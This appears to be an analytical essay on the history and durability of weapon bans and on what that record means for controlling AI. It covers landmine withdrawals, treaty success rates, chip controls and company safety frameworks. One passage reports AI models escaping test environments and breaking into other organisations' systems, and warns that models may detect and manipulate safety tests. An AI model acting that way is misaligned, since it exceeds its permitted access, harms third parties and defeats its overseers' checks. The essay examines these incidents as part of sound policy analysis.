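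Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025 that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, followed by Finland in July and Poland in August, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). All five had left by late February 2026, the first members to do so. Each cited the threat from Russia, which never joined the treaty and whose minefields had done much to stop Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023.

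Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines, more than a quarter of the number that members have destroyed. Finland plans to start making one million in 2028, according to The National (2026). The five countries must still follow older, weaker rules that require armies to keep mines away from civilians or to fence and mark minefields.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because members must give six months' notice, and a member still at war when the notice period ends remains bound until the war is over. In July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not allow suspension. Human Rights Watch reports that Ukraine has since made and used new mines, including some that drones can drop.

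The notice rule stops a member from legally leaving in the middle of a war, but it may also have encouraged worried governments to leave while they were still at peace, as Ukraine's neighbours did.

### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters many smaller bombs. Some of the smaller bombs fail to explode and lie on the ground like mines. More than 100 countries have joined the 2008 treaty that bans these weapons, but Russia, Ukraine and the United States have not. Russia and Ukraine have both fired them since 2022, and in 2023 the United States began sending them to Ukraine, which was short of ordinary shells.

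Scharre and Lamberth (2022) counted this ban among the largely successful ones, but they also quoted Crootof's warning that a ban can hardly be called successful if the states that make or use the weapon stay out. The war in Ukraine supports the warning, because the treaty did not restrain either army. Its members may still have refrained from using the weapon in other conflicts.

The treaty's main rule is a complete ban, but Scharre and Lamberth point out that the drafters wrote complicated exceptions into the definitions. For example, members may keep some shells that release fewer than ten larger bombs if each bomb finds its own target and can destroy itself. Such exceptions let governments accept a simple public rule without giving up every weapon they wanted to keep.

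### Who left and who stayed

One reading of the landmine withdrawals is that a ban lasts only while nobody needs the weapon. Campaigners reply that the withdrawals "do not define the treaty". It still has 162 members, 157 of which report having no stored mines, and Lebanon joined in 2026 while it was in the middle of a conflict. These are both fair descriptions, but they give weight to different countries:

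| Countries that have joined the treaty | Number | How many left |
|---|---|---|
| NATO countries with a land border with Russia | 6 | 5 |
| Ukraine | 1 | None, but it claims to have suspended the treaty |
| All others | 160 | None |

Only 3% of members left the landmine treaty, but they were five of the six NATO countries that border Russia. The sixth is Norway, whose border with Russia is short and in the far north. Most of the 160 remaining members do not expect a powerful neighbour to invade across a long land border, so their membership is weak evidence of what they would do if they faced that threat. Lebanon is better evidence for the campaigners, but one country cannot outweigh the pattern along Russia's border.

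The treaty is still useful despite that pattern. Mines have recently hurt far more people in Myanmar, Syria and Afghanistan than in the countries that left. Rebels and smugglers cannot get mines that have been destroyed, and clearing a field protects the people who farm it even if a distant government changes its mind about the ban. The new mines in Poland and Finland will add little to the casualties while they stay in storage. A war could change that quickly, and exports could spread the harm further. Polish officials have already raised the possibility of selling mines to allies.

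The five countries that left the landmine treaty did not abandon every weapon ban when they felt threatened. Mines can slow an invading army along hundreds of kilometres of border at low cost, while gas would help a defender much less and would probably anger the defender's allies. On 24 November 2026, Poland and Estonia won seats on the council that oversees the chemical weapons ban. They received 117 and 111 votes, and Russia lost with 46, according to UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body*.

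## What the cases add up to when counted

Examples from a single country can support opposite views of whether weapon bans last. Poland has new landmines, which suggests that bans collapse, but it also supports the ban on gas. One way to avoid picking examples is to count every known case and work out what share of controls succeeded. Forecasters call this share a base rate and often start from it before looking at the details of a new case.

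The best list for this purpose is the appendix to Scharre and Lamberth's 2022 paper, which covers 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. Each row gives the date, the kind of rule, the motive and a short verdict on whether the attempt succeeded. An attempt counts as a success if it restrained what states developed, built, deployed or used. The table comes from Scharre's 2020 doctoral thesis, so some verdicts may be older than the paper.

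### The tally

The verdicts are phrases, so counting them requires a rule. In the tally below, each row counts once, however many treaties it covers. Unqualified verdicts of "successful" go in the first group, and qualified ones go in the second. "Mixed" and "some success" count as mixed. So does the 1868 ban on exploding bullets, since technology overtook it but armies still follow it in spirit.

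| Outcome | Rows | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 14 | Weapons in Antarctica, blinding lasers |
| Successful with exceptions | 10 | Spread of nuclear weapons, chemical weapons |
| Mixed | 5 | Incendiary weapons, missile exports |
| Short-lived or collapsed | 6 | Size of navies, missile defences |
| Failed | 6 | Crossbows, bombing of undefended cities |
| Unknown | 3 | Ancient Indian rules |

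Of the 41 attempts with a known outcome, 24 (59%) mostly or fully succeeded. That is much higher than we would expect if controls tended to wear away. But three of the scores need to be reconsidered, because historians have corrected the evidence for one and later events have made the other two out of date.

Scharre and Lamberth rate Japan's limits on gun-making as a success that lasted about 250 years. The shoguns kept control of the big workshops, but a lord built guns in secret and villagers bought unregistered ones, so "successful with exceptions" fits better.

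The table also lists the limits on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons as an unqualified success, but the last of them expired in February 2026. Scharre and Lamberth describe two other superpower agreements, on missile defences and intermediate-range missiles, as having succeeded during the Cold War and then collapsed. The warhead limits would belong in the same group if they were classified consistently.

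But success in their sense depends on what states do, and so far states have not acted much differently. Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, points out that the United States, Russia and China each still have fewer than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, the New START limit. He proposes that all three promise to stay below it, a promise that satellites could check without inspectors. He also warns that increases are hard to stop once governments have planned for them, so compliance without a treaty may not last.

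Landmines were rated "generally successful, with some exceptions." Since then, five members have left the treaty, and Ukraine, still a member, has made and used new mines. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) lists Poland among five countries that now seem to be producing or developing mines. The other 161 members have mostly complied, so "mixed" seems a fair rating.

Scharre and Lamberth partly anticipated this. They noted in 2022 that Ukraine and Finland had talked of leaving as early as 2014, and that other countries might wonder whether international goodwill was worth giving up a useful weapon. In a case study in the same paper, they described the restraint produced by the landmine and cluster munition treaties as mixed, so the scores in their table were more favorable than their discussion.

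| Outcome | Original scores | Revised scores |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 14 | 12 |
| Successful with exceptions | 10 | 10 |
| Mixed | 5 | 6 |
| Short-lived or collapsed | 6 | 7 |
| Failed | 6 | 6 |
| Unknown | 3 | 3 |

The number of successes falls from 24 to 22, and the rate from 59% to 54%. A more generous scorer who still counted the warhead limits as a success would get 56%. A harsher scorer would get 49% by also counting two more cases as mixed: cluster munitions and the biological weapons treaty, which the Soviet Union belonged to while it built a huge secret arsenal. People argue fiercely about these cases, but rescoring a few of them can't change the total much.

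### If success must last 50 years

A control that has lasted 20 years counts as much in the tally as one that has lasted 200. If a success had to last at least 50 years from when states signed the agreement or a ruler gave the order, 14 of the 22 revised successes would qualify. The other eight, including the bans on chemical weapons (1993) and blinding lasers (1995), have not failed but are too recent to qualify.

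The success rate then depends heavily on how one treats recent attempts:

| Attempts included | Lasted 50 years | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with a known outcome | 14 | 41 | 34% |
| All except the eight recent successes | 14 | 33 | 42% |
| Only those that began at least 50 years ago | 14 | 26 | 54% |

The first method counts the laser ban as a failure because it is only 31 years old. The second drops recent successes but keeps recent failures, such as the collapsed treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Kelly's chart of bans had a similar fault, because it left out bans that were still in force. The third method is the fairest, and it gives the same 54% as before. On this evidence, requiring 50 years makes little difference to the rate, though it leaves far fewer cases.

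The warhead limits are hard to classify. On the day New START expired, the Russian official Dmitry Medvedev wrote that the United States and Russia had no treaty limiting their strategic nuclear forces for the first time since 1972 (Salon, *We're at risk of an arms race*, 2026). If the treaties since 1972 count as one control, it lasted 53 years and passes the test even though it has ended, which raises the rate to 58%.

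Medvedev's version omits the gap between SALT I, which expired in 1977, and START I, which took effect in 1994. In between, no ratified treaty capped the number of long-range missiles, although both governments kept informally to agreed limits until 1986. No treaty in the series was in force for more than 15 years. The superpowers' restraint lasted because they kept negotiating replacements, which they have now stopped doing.

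### Treaties without inspectors

Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined a larger set, 128 arms control treaties signed between 1817 and 2021, using a database at Uppsala University in Sweden. They did not score whether the treaties worked. Instead they sorted them by how the members check on one another:

- Verified compliance: an independent body can confirm what governments say.
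- Demonstrated compliance: governments report on themselves, and nobody checks.
- Consultation: members can raise concerns, but nothing binding follows.
- No oversight.

The last group is the largest, with nearly 40% of the treaties. Wan and colleagues also found that governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START. They call this decline the "Great Expiry".

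The number of new verified treaties doesn't measure how long existing ones last. If there were 20 verified treaties, and over the next 20 years governments added none and abandoned two, 90% of the original treaties would still be in force. To show that verified agreements don't last, we would need to know how many of those in force ended in each decade. Some important ones have ended, including the treaties on intermediate-range missiles and on conventional forces in Europe, but inspectors still work under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention.

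The 1990s were also an unusual decade to measure from, because the Cold War had just ended and former enemies had large arsenals that they wanted to get rid of. Governments may need fewer new treaties once the old ones cover a subject. By the 2000s, for example, they had already banned chemical weapons almost everywhere and did not need another ban.

The 40% figure also doesn't show how many treaties are failing. Armies have mostly obeyed the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which have no inspectors, while the treaty on conventional forces in Europe collapsed despite very close inspections. Governments tend to demand inspectors where they expect somebody to cheat, so a simple comparison of treaties with and without inspectors could make inspection look less useful than it is.

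### Do treaties change what states do?

Even a treaty that everyone obeys may have achieved nothing if its members would have behaved the same way without it. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, looked for evidence on this question in research on treaties of every kind. Over ten years they searched 11 databases and reviewed 24,096 records, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. Of these, 82 studies covering 53 treaties gave enough detail to combine statistically.

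Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments intended. They found no measurable effect, on average, from treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems and the sea. Some may have done harm. Countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had more child labour afterwards, perhaps because repressive governments signed it for the diplomatic credit and faced few consequences for ignoring it.

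Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only feature of a treaty's design associated with better results. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, explains in the Nautilus interview *Do International Treaties Work?* that enforcement means a court, committee or other legal authority can impose a specific penalty, such as fining a country or expelling it. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference, according to Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*.

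This result fits several of the cases. Allied inspectors knew that Germany was breaking the Versailles limits, and the IAEA caught North Korea in 1992, but nobody did enough about it in either case. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, restricted trade with countries that stayed out. But a link between enforcement and success does not prove that enforcement causes success. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already mean to keep.

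The finding on security treaties is weaker than it sounds. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and tariffs, the researchers converted every result into a Z-statistic, the size of an effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). Suppose a treaty cuts deaths by 10%. If the standard error is 10 percentage points, Z is 1, which is weak evidence of any effect. With four times as much data, the standard error would be about 5 points and Z would be 2, which most researchers would accept as statistically significant, although the treaty would still cut deaths by 10%.

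Few countries try to build a nuclear weapon, so even a large effect on their number may produce a small Z. The average effect across treaties can also be small when some of them worked, as Fuhrmann and Lupu's results suggest the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. In arms control, the main penalty for cheating is often outside the treaty, since the other side can build more weapons without needing a court or committee.

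Poirier and Hoffman add that studies found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. They suggest that the negotiations themselves change how governments think. Governments may also sign when they have already decided to change. In 2005 the political scientist Jana von Stein argued that treaties mostly screen countries, meaning that the countries that join are those already willing to comply. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) replies that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them. If so, membership may still affect countries even if willing ones are more likely to join.

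### Which way the counts lean

Counting avoids the problem of hand-picked examples only if the list is a fair sample. Scharre and Lamberth's list is not, and they don't claim it is. It leaves out weapons that nobody tried to control, and they write that arms control is the exception because states usually compete in weapons without any limits. If there had been 200 important weapons and governments had successfully controlled 22 of them, the success rate would be 11%, not 54%. The 54% figure is therefore much too high as a guide to whether the world will control a new weapon, though the omission doesn't matter for judging whether an existing control will last.

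The table also leaves out most failed negotiations, which makes agreement look easier than it is. It includes the unratified ban on submarines, but not the Baruch Plan, the superpowers' talks on anti-satellite weapons or the inspection system for germ weapons that the United States rejected in 2001.

Easy cases raise the rate further. Of the 26 attempts that began at least 50 years ago, ten concerned things that offered armies little. Four kept weapons away from Antarctica, the Moon, the seabed and outer space. The other six covered poison, poisoned bullets, expanding bullets, exploding bullets, saw-backed bayonets and weapons that cause needless injury. Scharre and Lamberth report that Germany withdrew its saw-backed bayonets in the First World War after hearing that British and French troops tortured and killed soldiers who carried them. Germany lost little by doing so, because an ordinary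 bayonet would serve.

| Attempts that began at least 50 years ago | Lasted 50 years | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons or places of little military value | 8 | 10 | 80% |
| All others | 6 | 16 | 38% |

The six cases in the bottom row are Japan's limits on gun-making, the Geneva Protocol, the limits on nuclear tests, the nuclear-free zones, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the biological weapons treaty. Only the nuclear-free zones have a score with no qualification. Some controls on weapons that states wanted have lasted more than half a century, but hardly ever without violations. Sorting the cases this way relies on hindsight, since a weapon's value often looks clearer after a ban has held.

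Forgotten cases of restraint bias the table in the other direction, so it understates how often people hold back. When governments drop a weapon without signing anything, they leave no treaty for a scholar to list. Scharre and Lamberth include three such cases: neutron bombs, anti-satellite weapons and the bayonets. Maas's list suggests that there were many more, though most of its entries were not weapons.

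The rows also depend on one another. Two peace conferences at The Hague, in 1899 and 1907, account for at least part of eight rows. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons accounts for four more, and the Outer Space Treaty for two, one for space and one for the Moon. Together these make up almost a third of the table. Scharre and Lamberth think that one success often leads to another, and that the landmine ban probably made the ban on cluster munitions possible. Withdrawals may spread in the same way. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025 and the landmine treaty that December.

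This dependence does not clearly push the rate up or down, but it makes the rate less certain. If the 41 attempts were a random sample of independent cases, the usual margin of error around 54% would be about 15 points either way. If they contain only as much information as 20 independent cases, the margin is about 22 points, and the true rate could be from roughly a third to three-quarters.

Finally, the table can't include a failure that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to compile it. The same problem affects the record of 81 years without nuclear war. It makes the controls on nuclear weapons, and perhaps those on germs, look safer than they may have been. It doesn't affect most of the other rows, because a failure like that of the crossbow ban left people alive to record it.

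## Does the record carry over to AI?

The success rate of past weapon controls is a fair guide to AI only if AI resembles those weapons in the ways that affected whether controls worked. Seven features helped decide the earlier cases. AI looks hard to control on five of them, and the picture is mixed on the other two, the number of producers and the warning that small accidents give.

| Feature | An earlier case | AI |
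|---|---|---|
| Civilian uses | A vaccine plant can look like a germ factory | One model can write software, plan deliveries or pick targets |
| Cost of copying | Every cannon needed its own metal and foundry work | Training a model is expensive, but copying it costs almost nothing |
| Price over time | Guns reached English shoemakers within a few decades | The computing needed for a given ability keeps falling |
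| Number of producers | A few companies made most CFCs | A few companies build the strongest models, but anyone can download weaker ones |
| Verification | Satellites could count missile silos | Large data centres are easy to see, but the software inside them is not |
| Military value | Armies lost little by giving up expanding bullets | Many armed forces expect AI to change how wars are won |
| Small accidents | Airlines had many to learn from, nuclear forces very few | Many so far, though the worst failures might come without one |

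### Where a rule could draw the line

Lamberth and Scharre argue that states could not agree on "no AI" in the way they agreed on "no gas". AI has no settled definition, and it has so many uses that they compare such a ban to nineteenth-century governments declaring "No industrialization." Those governments did agree on rules for particular products of industry, such as submarines and exploding bullets. It was clear what counted as a submarine, although the submarine rules still failed in combat.

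A narrower rule has a better chance if outsiders can see whether a country is obeying it. Suppose governments fear swarms of small drones that hunt people without human help. They could allow only drones that a person steers, but the two kinds may look identical. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that governments could instead ban all small armed drones, much as Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missile regardless of warhead. Armies would then lose a weapon that the war in Ukraine has shown they value highly.

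A government could also pass an inspection and install forbidden software an hour after the inspectors left, a problem that missile inspectors never had. Devices that constantly monitor the software might prevent this, but an army that installed a routine update just before a crisis could then appear to be preparing to cheat. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a deal on AI weapons needs a great deal of inspection, but the computers that inspectors would examine also hold secrets that armies don't want to reveal.

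Wan and colleagues compare military AI with biological weapons. States can develop both with civilian equipment, and a model built for logistics can be used to choose targets. Wan and colleagues add that the powers that blocked inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001 now resist binding rules on autonomous weapons. If AI follows the same path, governments will sign treaties and report on their own compliance, but nobody will verify the reports.

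AI is probably easier to inspect than germ weapons, because a small laboratory can grow germs, while the strongest AI models come from huge data centres. But controls on AI may be harder to sustain, because commanders have many more reasons to want AI than they had to want germ weapons.

Wan and colleagues recommend the method that produced the cluster munitions treaty. A coalition of willing states fixed a goal and a two-year deadline, and allowed votes so that no single country could block the result. The treaty got 111 signatures, but none from the United States, Russia or China. The absence of the United States and China would matter even more for an AI treaty, since American and Chinese companies build nearly all the strongest models.

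### Chips in place of uranium

Advanced chips are the best candidate for inspectors to count. Developers train leading models on many thousands of them for weeks or months, and a handful of companies control essential steps in making the chips. Lamberth and Scharre think that controls on chips could work even if some chips get past them, because a banned developer needs so many.

Suppose a developer needs 100,000 chips, smugglers bring in 500 at a time, and customs officers catch one shipment in fifty. The chance that all 200 shipments get through unnoticed is less than 2%. Someone smuggling the 25 kg of uranium-235 for a bomb might need only one shipment, which would have a 98% chance of getting through. With these invented numbers, customs officers are much more likely to detect a large AI project than a small nuclear one, but detection helps only if somebody acts on it.

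The comparison with uranium no longer holds once training ends. Every bomb needs its own uranium, but a developer can copy a finished model as a file and run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. Meta tried to limit who could use its language model LLaMA, but the model leaked onto the internet in 2023. Lamberth and Scharre also report that developers released free equivalents of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, within 14 months.

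Better training methods weaken chip controls further. Between 2012 and 2021, the computing needed to reach a fixed score on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take 625 in three years and about 40 in six. The amount of uranium a bomb needs has never fallen nearly that fast. Chip controls can therefore restrict the newest abilities to a few groups for a time, but they cannot keep any particular ability scarce for long.

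A two-year delay may still be worth having, because it is long enough to patch software or prepare defences if somebody uses the time to do so.

### AI as a normal technology

"AI as Normal Technology" (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is more optimistic. It compares AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people had to reorganise their work around them. A model may gain a new ability quickly, but a hospital still needs years to test it, train staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. In their view, this gives regulators time to act, and most of the work of making AI safe happens where people use it.

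Narayanan and Kapoor also think that races to cut corners on safety are common and that governments know how to stop them. They cite steamboats, mines, meatpacking and early aviation. Britain's gunpowder mills, which Parliament eventually regulated, are another example. Narayanan and Kapoor are much less hopeful about non-proliferation. They expect too many people to be able to build capable models, so they would rather strengthen society's defences than try to limit who has the technology.

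Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on slow adoption, but an AI company doesn't need a hospital board's permission to use its own models for research. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying such work at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic had made about two years' worth of progress in one year and that AI caused most of the speed-up, although human researchers were still in charge. Hospitals and banks may well adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect while the models improve faster than regulators can study them.

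The mills and steamboats also had a government above them, which China and the United States do not.

### Machines that can work around a control

In all the earlier cases, the people who ran the controls had to guard against other people. The shoguns watched the lords, and nuclear inspectors watch governments. The weapons themselves had no goals, so nobody had to plan for a weapon that would try to escape control.

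Some AI systems pursue goals, at least for the length of a task, and in 2026 several got past restrictions while doing so. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. These incidents show that a system can defeat a barrier that nobody told it to attack, though they do not show that the models had lasting aims of their own.

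Testing also becomes less reliable with AI. Uranium weighs the same whether or not an inspector is watching, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. It adds that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind a safety assessment, which would make the assessment suspect.

AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* includes a similar point, that nuclear accidents are probably easier to manage than AI accidents because bombs and power plants are not intelligent systems that adapt. The nearest precedent is recombinant DNA, but the weakened bacteria biologists used could not plan an escape from the laboratory.

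History can therefore help us predict whether companies and governments will keep their promises about AI. It gives us almost no evidence about whether a control would hold against a system that plans better than the people who run it.

### Controls on AI since 2022

Governments and companies have been adding controls on AI for about four years, and loosening some of them for about two:

| Date | Change | Result |
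|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China | Added |
| July 2023 | Seven companies promise the White House that they will test models before release | Added |
| September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind its models | Added |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks | Added |
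| August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force | Added |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes an order that made companies report their largest training runs | Loosened |
| February 2025 | Google drops its pledge not to build AI for weapons | Loosened |
| April 2025 | OpenAI says it may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a risky model without them | Loosened |
| May 2025 | The United States reverses limits on chip exports to many countries | Loosened |
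| May 2025 | Anthropic turns on stricter safeguards, as it had promised | Kept |
| August 2025 | The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models take effect on time | Kept |
| December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell its powerful H200 chips to China | Loosened |
| January 2026 | California's law on the largest AI developers takes effect | Added |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its unconditional promise to pause | Loosened |
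| February 2026 | Anthropic keeps its limits on military use under pressure from the Pentagon | Kept |
| May 2026 | EU negotiators agree to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses | Loosened |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training and tightens its security rules | Added |
| September 2026 | Six companies sign a voluntary safety accord at the White House | Added |

The total is eight additions, seven loosenings and three controls kept under some strain. All seven loosenings have come since January 2025. Some of that timing is to be expected, because a control has to exist before anyone can weaken it, but politics also changed when Trump returned to office.

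### Anthropic's promise to pause

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in 2023. That framework set out levels of ability and the safeguards each one required, and Anthropic promised to stop developing and releasing models if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

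Anthropic loosened some details early on. In October 2024 it moved its full assessments from every three months to every six, because the shorter interval had forced its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. In May 2025, the month it began to apply its next level of security, it narrowed the list of insiders which that level had to stop. It argued that the dangers at that level came mainly from outside users who tricked a model, not from employees who stole one.

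Anthropic made a large change on 24 February 2026, when it gave up its unconditional promise to pause development. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that one-sided commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

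The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that Anthropic had broken promises that people relied on when making important decisions, and called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments." The policy does still contain some promises to delay, but they depend on what rivals do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead in building a highly capable model | To delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
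| All rivals with such models have strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A rival has a better safeguard at a reasonable cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and a rival is careless | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

Such conditions are defensible. Restraint over gas in the Second World War was also conditional, and a company that stops alone may let a careless rival take the lead. But a promise to pause matters most in a close race with a careless rival, and Anthropic now makes no firm promise for that case. It also admits that it will often lack the information to know whether it is in such a race.

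The policy was tested within nine months. One of its thresholds is reached when using AI to do the research doubles the pace of AI progress, so that two years of normal progress happen in one. If more computing power and better methods together normally produce a ninefold gain each year, the threshold is an 81-fold gain in a year, not an 18-fold one.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold. It is hard to tell when such a threshold has been crossed. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, but the policy measures from a different baseline, so this estimate does not settle the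 question. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, judging by what it expected from future models.

Under the 2023 policy, crossing a threshold without the matching safeguards meant a pause. It now leads to outside review and more security work, with a delay only in the situations that Anthropic listed. Anthropic has kept several of its weaker promises. It published its August risk report, let METR review part of it, and finished one of its public safety goals almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

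Anthropic also kept a more expensive promise. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that on the day Anthropic dropped the pause, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave it until the end of the week to relax its ban on using Claude for domestic surveillance and autonomous killing. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. Refusing lost Anthropic government business but did not let a rival build a better model first.

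### OpenAI, Google and the shared pledges

OpenAI published its framework in December 2023. In April 2025 it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, say so publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition limits the damage, but the least careful company could still set the level that others have to beat. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the revision had quietly dropped a requirement to test modified versions of OpenAI's models.

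The next revision went in the opposite direction. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began to rewrite its framework, paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of one kind of training on hold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that new monitoring adds about 20% to the company's computing costs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that in September the company gave its Astra model the highest danger rating for hacking, which none of its earlier models had received, and required stronger safeguards for its release.

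OpenAI may have weakened its internal checks at about the same time. The *Financial Times* reported that in July it had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). NASA's safety office formally existed for years while it lost staff and independence, so the team's existence would be weak evidence about whether OpenAI's checks had weakened.

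Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 and revised it twice in 2025. In the first revision, it warned that Google's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones, since the public would gain little if only one did. In the second, it added the risk that a model might manipulate people and said more about models that resist human control. All three companies have now tied some part of their safety policies to their rivals' behaviour.

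Google made its weapons pledge in 2018, when thousands of employees protested against its work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon, and dropped it less than seven years later. In February 2025 two senior executives explained the decision by citing global competition for AI leadership and arguing that democracies should lead. Human Rights Watch replied that the reversal showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law.

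Companies have kept the shared pledges of 2023 and 2024 unevenly. Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on their promises to the White House, based on what each had disclosed, and the average score was a little over half the maximum. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul pledge by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before it published safety information. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

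The accord of September 2026 has the same weakness. Companies that sign it are supposed to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee. No law requires any of this, and Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Outside checks can also turn out narrower in practice than companies promised. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has begun working with them. In a reply, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomes this but says the companies are not giving the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between access and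 secrecy in arms inspections.

### Laws

Governments have turned some of the companies' voluntary practices into legal duties. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine them.

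These laws are firmer than a pledge, but they leave companies a lot of freedom. A developer in California can weaken its framework if it publishes and explains the change. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company that spends billions on a model. Hoffman and colleagues found that enforcement was the design feature associated with successful treaties. If domestic laws work the same way, the size of the penalties will matter.

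The EU has already delayed parts of its AI Act. The rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing, were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards were not ready and businesses needed more time. A deal reached in May 2026 postpones most of these rules until December 2027 and the rest until August 2028. More than 100 civil-society groups objected that the wider package of changes would weaken people's rights. The delay does not affect the rules for general-purpose models, which matter more for catastrophic risks.

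American state AI laws also survived an attempt to block them in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation. Trump then ordered federal lawyers to challenge state laws in court, and Congress is still debating whether a federal law should override them. Trump had already revoked the main federal rule in January 2025, calling it a burden on innovation. Critics replied that officials would no longer get an early look at the most powerful models.

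### Chip exports

Chip controls have come under more commercial pressure than any other control on AI. The Trump administration reversed limits on exports to many countries in May 2025, arguing that they were too complicated and hurt American companies. In August it allowed some sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue, as AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying AI Race* (2025) reports. In December it also approved sales of the more powerful H200 chip.

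Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the restrictions on chip sales had not slowed China. Officials added that sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Senators from both parties replied that the chips could strengthen China's armed forces. One of them, John Kennedy, said he did not consider Huang an objective source.

On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. He blamed a long supply chain and said the company had never knowingly broken the rules, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). In June 2025 Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, after someone blocked inspections of some shipments. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled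 chips, and the Justice Department is investigating.

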